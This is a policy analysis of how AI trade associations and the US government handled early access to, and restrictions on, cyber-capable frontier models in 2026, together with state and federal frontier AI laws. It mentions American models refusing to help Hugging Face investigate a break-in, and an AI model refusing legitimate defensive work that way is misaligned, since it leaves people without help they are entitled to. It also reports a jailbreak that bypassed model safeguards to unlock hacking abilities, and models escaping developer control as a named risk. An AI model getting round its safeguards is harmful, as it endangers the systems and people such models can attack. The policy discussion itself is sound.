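The promised global alignment depends on governments that BSA cannot control. When a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos in June, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). A voluntary partnership could ask governments to avoid such differences in access, but it could not overrule an export order.

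### Three applicants

Three invented applicants show how the criteria might work.

The first is a security vendor with 4,000 employees and 20,000 business customers. It holds the usual certifications, has its own research team and regularly reports flaws to other companies, so it would do well on all three tests. One clause also says the partnership should "ultimately" serve organisations that defend their customers as well as those that defend themselves. The vendor is most at risk on the question about countries of concern, because a global company is more likely than a local one to have an office or an investor in one of them.

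The second is a rural hospital with 25 beds and two computer staff. It has clear local ownership and no foreign ties, and it provides a critical service. But it has never used advanced security tools and lacks the "scale, resources, governance, and operational maturity" listed in the capability test. Under a clause on cost, the partnership should consider removing barriers for "otherwise qualified" organisations. This would help a hospital that lacked only money, but this one also lacks experts.

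The third is a team of five volunteers who maintain an open-source file-compression program. Millions of devices contain their code, so they could do better than the vendor on impact, and the plan specifically supports efforts to secure open-source software. Their experience with outside researchers would count under the capability test. However, they have no certifications, budget or company behind them, and two contributors use pseudonyms. The partnership might struggle to establish who "materially influences" the project, as the stewardship test requires.

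The result would depend heavily on the weights that BSA left out. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Applicant | Stewardship | Capability | Impact | Average with equal weights | Average if impact counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Rural hospital | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Volunteer team | 6 | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

With equal weights, the vendor comes first. If impact counts for 60 per cent and the other tests for 20 per cent each, the volunteers come first. If applicants must score at least 6 on every test, only the vendor qualifies. All three methods are compatible with BSA's text.

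The hospital comes last under both sets of weights. That may be right if the aim is to choose who operates the model directly, since two overworked staff are unlikely to get much from it. The volunteers have a stronger complaint, because they know their code better than anyone and few others can approve a repair to it. An outside company that found a flaw would probably have to report it to them anyway.

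Anthropic's tiers suit smaller applicants better than BSA's plan does. An individual maintainer can apply for Defense Access with an identity document, and a hospital can apply if it meets security requirements such as replacing its access keys at least once a week. While BSA's plan mainly determines whether and when an organisation gets access, Anthropic's tiers also determine what the model will do for each user. A small applicant can therefore get limited help without qualifying for the most dangerous abilities.

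### BSA's interest and the case for large platforms

BSA represents companies that would be strong candidates for early access. One member, Microsoft, is a Glasswing partner and had already endorsed "phased and controlled access" in *From capability to responsibility* (2026). Several of the questions favor the size, certifications and track record that large software companies usually have.

BSA's second goal also suits its members commercially. The plan would spread the new abilities "through security platforms that organizations already rely upon". Companies that sell those platforms could receive the model early and then charge everyone else for products built on it. Organisations that could not get the model directly would depend more on those companies.

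But BSA's members do not all have the same interests. A software company without early access could lose business to one that had it, so published criteria and reasons for refusal would protect some members from others. The exit rule would also help members waiting for a model and hurt those already using it.

The best argument for giving large platforms priority is that they protect the most people. If the invented vendor finds a way to block an attack, it can update all 20,000 of its customers, whereas a hospital that finds the same method protects only itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) makes this argument for hospitals and utilities in particular, because they already use such products.

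Anthropic added a safety argument that the risk is greatest when someone can give a model instructions directly. A customer of a security product might receive only an alert or a suggested repair, with no way to ask the model for an attack. The vendor can therefore serve thousands of organisations without giving them direct access to the model.

The number of direct users matters because any one of them could let the model reach an attacker. If each user had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with 50 users, 18 per cent with 200 and 99 per cent with 5,000. The true risk for each user is unknown, and good security could make it much lower, but the increase in risk with each added user is a serious reason to start with a small group.

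These arguments support delivering protection through large companies, but they give less support to letting those companies decide who pays for it and how much. The hospital may not be able to afford the vendor's product, or may run an old medical device that the product does not cover. BSA's clause on cost could address the first problem if the partnership required early recipients to offer free or cheap protection to such organisations, but the plan does not include that condition.

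Both developers have begun to use this route. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. OpenAI's partner programme lets approved companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, build its models into theirs, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

### Whether early access leads to repairs

Early access has clearly helped defenders find flaws. By the beginning of June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious or critical ones. Maintainers fixed some flaws quickly. By the time Anthropic announced the project in April, they had fixed three of its main examples, in OpenBSD, the video program FFmpeg and the Linux kernel.

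Finding ten thousand flaws does not fix them, however, and Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. OpenAI was in a similar position in August. Besides the V8 flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, and OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

More early users could make the problem worse for small open-source projects. If ten companies scan the same program, its maintainers may receive ten reports of one flaw and have to read them all before they can fix it. BSA usefully asks the partnership to help "coordinate and deduplicate" both the search for flaws and the repairs.

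Funding for open-source work has mostly come as credits. Anthropic's original offer to Glasswing participants included up to 25 times as much in credits as in donations, and a fund it launched in August for open-source security offers another $35 million in credits. Credits are useful because models can both find flaws and write repairs. But a maintainer still has to check that a repair works and does not break something else, and credits do not pay for their time.

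BSA's plan would be stronger if it required recipients to report how many flaws they had fixed and how quickly. It covers an applicant's past record but includes no such requirement after admission. Yet in a separate paper in June, BSA had advised executives to track the average time their organisations took to fix a vulnerability. Tracking this for early recipients would show whether they were using their early access well.

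Elsewhere, BSA has paid more attention to repairs. In *AI, Sovereignty, and Security* (October 2026), Krishnamoorthy and Young repeated its request for a phased rollout and called for support for developing and installing patches. They also recommended "virtual patches", which block an attack while the underlying flaw remains. These would help organisations such as the rural hospital, which often have to wait for a supplier to fix its software.

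### What banks, hospitals and utilities have asked for

Associations outside the software industry have put more emphasis on helping organisations that would not qualify for early access. On May 14, associations from critical industries sent the administration a letter and an action plan. ICBA's *Leading American Trade Associations Urge Federal Action to Address AI-Enabled Cyber Risk* (2026) lists energy, financial services, health care and chemical distribution among the sectors represented. The signatories wanted "immediate Federal action" and warned that AI was increasing the pressure on already labour-intensive patching, according to American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026).

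Small banks had a particular grievance because large banks had received an early look at Mythos. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) asked for AI security tools, better-trained staff and a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would work together. The June order included a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. It also told agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*.

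ICBA welcomed the order. In a statement for a Senate hearing on June 11, ICBA (2026) said it hoped that the recognition of community banks would lead to "equitable access to federal AI security resources and coordination". This differs from BSA's request because a community bank could receive a warning, a patch or a government-funded service without operating the model.

Health systems have sought a say on Mythos, according to *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* in Becker's Hospital Review. Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health, a large system based in Philadelphia, described plans for same-day patching, closer work with suppliers and partnerships with AI companies to review code. A system of that size may be able to use a frontier model itself. Rural hospitals already needed help before Mythos. In January the American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member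 organisations, supported a Senate bill on rural hospital cybersecurity in a letter (AHA, 2026).

The two sets of requests are compatible. Early recipients could find flaws and prepare fixes, and the clearinghouse could pass them to banks, hospitals and utilities in order of urgency. But BSA's plan does not mention the clearinghouse or require early recipients to share their findings with it. Without that link, a small hospital's protection would depend on which products it could afford and how quickly its suppliers acted.

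## How associations responded to case-by-case restrictions

BSA objected to "informal, case-by-case processes" for deciding who gets a powerful model early. In 2026 the federal government also restricted particular companies and models case by case. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, forced the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June, and two weeks later asked OpenAI to limit a launch. The associations had wanted review to stay voluntary, and these decisions gave them a reason to want rules for the government as well.

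### The supply chain risk letter

In the first dispute, over a contract, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". On February 27, 2026, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using that technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Neither man cited any legal authority, according to the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

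SIIA, TechNet, CCIA and BSA wrote to Trump on March 4, asking him to reconsider and to use "established procurement and statutory processes" instead (TechNet, *Advancing American AI Innovation*, 2026). They argued that treating an American company like a foreign adversary would discourage innovation and help China sell its own AI abroad. They copied eight officials on the letter, but not Hegseth. ITI wrote to Hegseth separately the same day, according to Reuters' *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026).

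Neither letter named Anthropic. The four associations wrote that they were concerned about the precedent "rather than the treatment of any one company". This wording suited associations whose members compete for the same contracts, because a company can object to a precedent without defending a rival. OpenAI, for example, signed its own agreement for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. CCIA (2026), however, named Anthropic in the headline of its own press release. Its president, Matt Schruers, said that American companies need "clear process and business certainty".

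The letters did not stop the designation. By the evening of March 5, the Pentagon had formally notified Congress that Anthropic's products posed a "significant supply chain risk", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic sued, and on March 16 TechNet, CCIA, ITI and SIIA filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders to a case advise the court. TechNet's announcement (2026) does not list BSA. Later that month, a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation. Senator Warner credited technology workers and companies, civil society groups and retired military leaders for speaking out (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth’s Designation of Anthropic*, 2026). With so many groups on Anthropic's side, it is hard to tell how much the associations' brief contributed.

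MLex's *Tech trade groups back Anthropic in fight against 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that CCIA and other groups asked the judge in the case on June 16 to rule for Anthropic without a trial. By then the government had imposed a second restriction on the company.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter". The department can use such a letter to require one company to get a licence for particular exports without changing the published rules for everyone else. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5, or giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced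 AI Models* (2026).

The concern was a jailbreak that researchers had reportedly found, which bypassed the models' safeguards and gave access to their full hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for all users worldwide.

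#### The legal basis

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, considered this use of both unprecedented. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

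The government's position also had some support. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. Loveless noted in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

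The June order's clause against mandatory licensing did not protect Anthropic, because Commerce relied on other laws.

#### Partial access, then full access

Individuals organised the first public protest. By June 15, more than 30 people from universities and companies such as Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom had signed a "Free Fable" letter, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*. They asked officials to consult industry and academia, make rules democratically, enforce them openly, and give companies time to fix problems. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepted that governments may regulate their companies but wanted a more transparent process.

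On June 26 Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let more than 100 companies use the model again. Fable 5 remained blocked, even though it was the version with stronger protections for general use. Officials did not explain why, but they may have worried more about a jailbreak in a public product than in one limited to vetted organisations. Commerce removed the controls on both models on June 30.

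OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a limited preview for about 20 partners. The company said the government had requested the limited release and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change from an open launch "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

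| Model | Restriction began | Selected partners had access | Government allowed general access | How the government acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | June 26 | June 30 | Export control letter |
| Fable 5 | June 12 | Not during the restriction | June 30 | Export control letter |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | June 26 | July 8 | Informal request |

The request to OpenAI had no announced legal basis. The company could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. That description is fair for these three models, since general access to each depended on a government decision, but the three cases do not establish that every later model was treated the same way.

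### From voluntary review to a formal process

SIIA responded most directly. Its policy chief, Paul Lekas, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". He said the industry wanted to avoid releases that depended on "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process", PYMNTS reported. According to The Next Web, he described a "coordinated push for an actual framework" that Washington would codify by executive order or legislation. He also warned that companies would keep receiving unpredictable treatment unless they agreed on a standard approach to safety.

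This was a change of emphasis from earlier in June, when associations had praised the order for being voluntary and CCIA had asked for regulation that "preserves flexibility". Flexibility became less attractive after officials used it to shut down a product. But Lekas did not ask for mandatory review. A formal process can set which agency decides, what standard it applies and how long it takes, while still leaving developers free to decline. SIIA already favored formal rules, having supported a statute for the government's testing office since 2024.

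Some executives told Politico that the administration's approach was more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, called the new approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed it on a lack of preparation and expert staff. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the government's concerns were legitimate but that it was probably overreacting.

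The companies' preference makes commercial sense. In the earlier hypothetical example, an 18-day shutdown of the leading model alone would cost its developer $180 million, compared with about $7 million for a 30-day review of every competing model. Unlike a delay before launch, a shutdown after launch also disrupts customers who have built products on the model.

#### Who spoke and who stayed quiet

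Any public criticism of the June restrictions by the other ten associations attracted little notice. ITI's Mike Flynn testified to the Senate on June 11, a day too early to address them. CCIA's June 16 court filing concerned the supply chain designation. BSA wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee on July 10, but its letter opened with policies to speed up AI adoption. Some associations may have complained in private.

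Fear may explain part of this silence. Industry representatives told Politico they were afraid to press the White House for clarity, and one adviser to major developers compared the situation to "walking on eggshells". Companies worried that lobbying too hard could lead to export controls or other retaliation. These sources were anonymous, and there is no public proof that the June 12 letter was a reprisal. But Anthropic was already in court against the administration when the letter arrived, so other companies had reason to be careful.

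An association can object to a case-by-case restriction without exposing any one member. The four associations used this advantage in March, when they defended a precedent without naming Anthropic. It was harder to use in June because the government's stated reason for the restriction was a security flaw in a particular product, and an association that objected might have seemed to vouch for that product's safety.

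Export controls also divided the associations' own members. ITI had supported Anthropic in March, in its letter to Hegseth and in court. Around the beginning of September, however, ITI urged Congress to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence policy bill. Anthropic then quit the association over the chip legislation, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026).

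### The August framework

Over the summer, officials worked on the voluntary framework that the June order required. In early July they were talking with AI companies about benchmarks, timelines and access in the United States and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). That month, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process, according to *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (Axios, 2026).

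On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been complete by its deadline but would not describe its contents. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and the official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

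The next day the White House reviewed the framework with those three developers, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Neither Axios nor Nolan mentions an industry association among those consulted. The largest developers could speak for themselves, so the associations' smaller members had more to lose if the associations were left out.

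Nolan's sources and other press reports give a partial picture of what the framework contains:

- It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
- A developer may submit a model for up to 30 days, as close as possible to its launch-ready form.
- Officials from several agencies conduct the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail.

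Axios also reported limits on employees' access to a model under review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. That could hurt a developer that relies on its newest model to write code or do research, and might also be a reason to decline review.

It is less clear whether the classified benchmark for covered models was ready on time. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote on September 8 that the benchmark appeared to have missed the August 1 deadline. The White House's statement was about the framework, a separate document. Developers could therefore have had a procedure for submitting models before officials had decided which models it covered.

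#### Complaints from smaller and open-weight developers

Smaller developers worried that they had little say in a framework that large competitors had helped shape, and that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had examined. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, but even companies that work with them were unsure whether they could submit one voluntarily.

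Being left out also spares an open-weight developer a wait of up to 30 days and any limits on its staff. The July open-weights statement was also meant to avoid restrictions, though there is no public evidence that it caused the exclusion. Whether a developer gains or loses depends on its customers. A bank may want a model that officials have reviewed, while a start-up may care more about price.

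The exclusion covers some of the models that worry U.S. officials most, including those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were unlikely to join a voluntary American process anyway. Leaving out American open-weight models is the larger gap, because nobody can recall them after release.

### The campaign to publish it

Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. In a letter on August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration what its standards and legal authorities were, which agencies were responsible, and how an affected company could present evidence or appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

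Protect Democracy made freedom of information requests to four agencies on August 7 and sued them on September 1. It wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part, the legal authority, and the criteria for access to models. It said it was not seeking classified benchmarks or thresholds. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the usual pace of litigation was too slow because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months.

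On September 9 a coalition of 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for national security, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could distort the market and "enable regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

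None of the eleven industry associations signed. The only signatory that resembles a trade association is the National Association of Voice Actors. The associations may not have been invited, but they also had reasons not to sign. Their largest members had already seen the framework, so publication would mainly help companies that had not. Many of the signatories also favour stricter regulation than the associations do. A company that feared retaliation in June would also be unlikely to want its association to accuse the White House of secrecy in September.

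BSA published its plan for early access on the same day as the coalition's letter. BSA asked for transparent criteria and reasons for refusal in a future partnership. These measures would have addressed some of the coalition's concerns, but BSA did not join the demand to release the existing framework.

The formal process Lekas requested could also have been confidential. A confidential framework can give Google or OpenAI most of the certainty they need, provided officials follow it. But it gives very little certainty to a software company that builds on their models and cannot tell when the next one will arrive or which competitors will get it first. SIIA and BSA both represent such companies, so publishing the framework would have helped many of their members.

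The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News.

### Speed, secrecy and predictability

The government's best argument for acting without a settled procedure is that some dangers require an immediate response. If a jailbreak lets anyone use a model to find and exploit software flaws, attackers could do serious damage while an agency collected comments on a draft rule. The five senators accepted the need for speed and wanted clear standards that would still allow the government "to act quickly when genuine risks arise".

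Urgency explains the June 12 order better than it explains the next 18 days. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private, and the public never learned why Fable 5 stayed blocked after Mythos 5 had partly returned. An emergency procedure could let officials suspend a model immediately, then require them to give the developer their reasons, a chance to respond and a date for a decision. The Center for American Progress proposed a similar procedure, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These duties would begin after the suspension, so they would not delay it.

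Preparation might also have made the restriction narrower. Commerce took two weeks to exempt trusted partners. If it had had a list of them ready on June 12, it could have let them keep using Mythos 5 to repair their systems. The Free Fable signatories complained that the government had taken the best models "away from defenders".

Keeping the tests secret makes them harder for developers to game and for foreign governments to learn from. But the June order lets officials share the threshold with developers, the ones who could game it. Keeping the threshold from everyone else therefore does more to hinder foreign governments from learning from it than to prevent gaming.

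Neither reason applies to most of what Protect Democracy requested. Attackers would gain little from knowing which law the government relied on, how long a review could last or how a company could appeal. The case for naming trusted partners is less clear, because the names could show hackers whom to target for access to a model. But Anthropic had published the names of its first Glasswing partners, apparently judging that risk acceptable.

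Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could replace company-specific letters with a published control based on technical parameters. The same rule would then apply to all developers, and they would know in advance when they needed a licence. But it would reveal some of what the NSA wants to keep classified. A partial solution would be to publish the procedure and share the parameters in confidence with every developer whose models might reach them, including small developers.

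Unpredictable restrictions also weaken security if they drive customers to Chinese models. The senators gave two examples, but neither is conclusive. A Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension, which reflects investors' expectations but doesn't show whether customers switched. And after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. The senators suggested that unclear government demands were making American developers too cautious. Developers also have their own reasons to refuse such requests, so the restrictions may not have been the cause.

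On balance, there is a strong case for publishing the procedure but a weak one for publishing the thresholds. The associations could have argued only for publishing the procedure, and SIIA came closest to doing so.

### The Clayton task force

The administration's next step was an agreement with companies, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House at the end of September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it provides for internal controls and independent audits. No law enforces it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but said other questions remained unanswered.

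On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He did not mention industry associations, though they could take part on behalf of their members.

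The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models.

Developers face more immediate demands. Michael is to build a system for them to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the system works, officials could learn of the next serious jailbreak from the model's developer sooner than they might from another company. But a developer will be reluctant to report a flaw if it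 expects to lose its product within ninety minutes. Clear rules on what happens after a report would therefore help both the government and the industry.

The September accord could also change the role of associations. It encourages AI companies to meet regularly to set standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen, predicts that Clayton will let the six signatories form a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton oversaw one such organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokers, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

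Such an organisation would set standards for its members, whereas an ordinary association mainly lobbies the government. It would overlap with the Frontier Model Forum, although Microsoft, one of the Forum's founders, did not sign the accord. Nguyen doubted that anyone would trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He proposed adding banks and health care companies that use frontier models, government laboratories and public interest groups. He did not include small software companies, which would still need BSA, SIIA or ACT to represent them.

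Advocates of stricter rules moved quickly to influence the task force's work. In late October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to create new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). BSA's October paper on AI and security repeated its request for phased release. But no association had made a comparably prominent proposal for the task force by early December, seven weeks into its work.

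The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan. Lekas had said in June that the industry wanted the federal government to codify a framework. An executive order could do this, but a president could revoke it, so a lasting framework would require legislation from Congress.

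## Federal bills and state laws

California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI before members of Congress published a draft federal bill in June 2026. Several associations had opposed the state bills, including early versions that could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. Once those bills became law, the associations had another reason to want a federal law, because it could override the state ones.

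### What California and New York asked of developers

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained, and required annual independent audits starting in 2026.

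SB 1047 left the decision to release a model to the developer, so it did not amount to mandatory pre-approval. The state's attorney general could sue later if the developer broke the law.

TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Industry opponents argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology, and that a developer could not foresee every way people might use its model. They also warned that the shutdown rule would discourage open-weight releases, since developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener responded by limiting the rule to copies under the developer's control. The objection about foresight was harder to answer, although the bill required only reasonable care.

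Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the day it is released, and those above the revenue threshold must include the results of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

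TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 53 focused on large developers even though smaller ones could build equally dangerous models. Newsom had made a similar point about SB 1047. But extending the rules to smaller developers would have conflicted with the industry's usual request to spare small firms.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially much closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write a safety protocol, record their tests and put safeguards in place before release. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

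Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA, CCIA and others had written to legislative leaders a month earlier. In their letter, they called a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" a primary concern, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). They also thought it was unfair to make developers address potential harm in advance.

The description was accurate, since the bill did require precautions before anyone had been hurt, but it is less convincing as an objection. The usual alternative, letting victims sue afterwards, works when a company can pay for the damage it causes, but no company could compensate the victims of a biological attack that killed thousands of people. The associations had a stronger objection to the vague term "unreasonable risk", because a developer that misjudged what the term meant could face a penalty of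 up to $10 million for a first violation.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewritten law has no ban on releasing models. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows.

| Bill | Main duties before or at release | Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Outcome |
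|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, risk assessment | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Published framework and model report | No | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE, as first passed | Safety protocol, test records, safeguards | Yes | Rewritten before it took effect |
| RAISE, as amended | Published framework and model report | No | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

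Illinois lawmakers passed a third frontier law, SB 315, in May 2026.

### Why associations want preemption

Preemption is a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further. Many in the AI industry want a ceiling so that developers follow one set of rules and associations need to lobby only Congress.

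Two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws failed in 2025. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. In December negotiators left similar language out of the annual defence policy bill after state legislators and attorneys general protested. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting federal ones in their place, so senators who worried about AI had little reason to support it.

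Combining preemption with federal oversight allows a bargain in which supporters of regulation get binding national rules and the industry gets relief from state laws. Many companies would presumably prefer modest federal rules with preemption to a growing number of state laws. Without preemption, the same federal rules would add to their duties. TechNet used the language of this bargain when President Trump released a legislative framework for AI, reporting "growing recognition that a federal framework is essential".

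### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first bipartisan version of the bargain in early June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would write CAISI into law, and also covers subjects from school curricula to data centre cooling.

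#### Who would have had to do what

The draft uses the same computing threshold as the California law, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and defines two groups of developers. A company that trains a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer" if its revenue in the previous year was more than $50 million, and a "large frontier developer" if it was more than $500 million. Both figures include the revenue of affiliated companies.

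All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

- by giving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that is not publicly available
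- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Large developers would also publish a safety framework and submit to audits by an "independent verification organisation", a private body with a licence from CAISI. The audits would work as follows:

1. CAISI checks the auditor's methods and its independence from the AI industry before granting a licence.
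2. The developer hires the auditor and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. The auditor reports to CAISI twice a year on whether the developer follows its framework and whether its safeguards are adequate.
4. The developer tells CAISI what it will do about any problems, and the auditor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
5. If the developer's failure to comply poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the case to the Attorney General within seven days.

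Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This standard is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because an auditor would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small and uncertain chance of disaster. Two competent auditors could easily disagree. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so lenient auditors might attract more customers. CAISI could limit this danger by revoking licences if it had enough staff to notice lenient audits.

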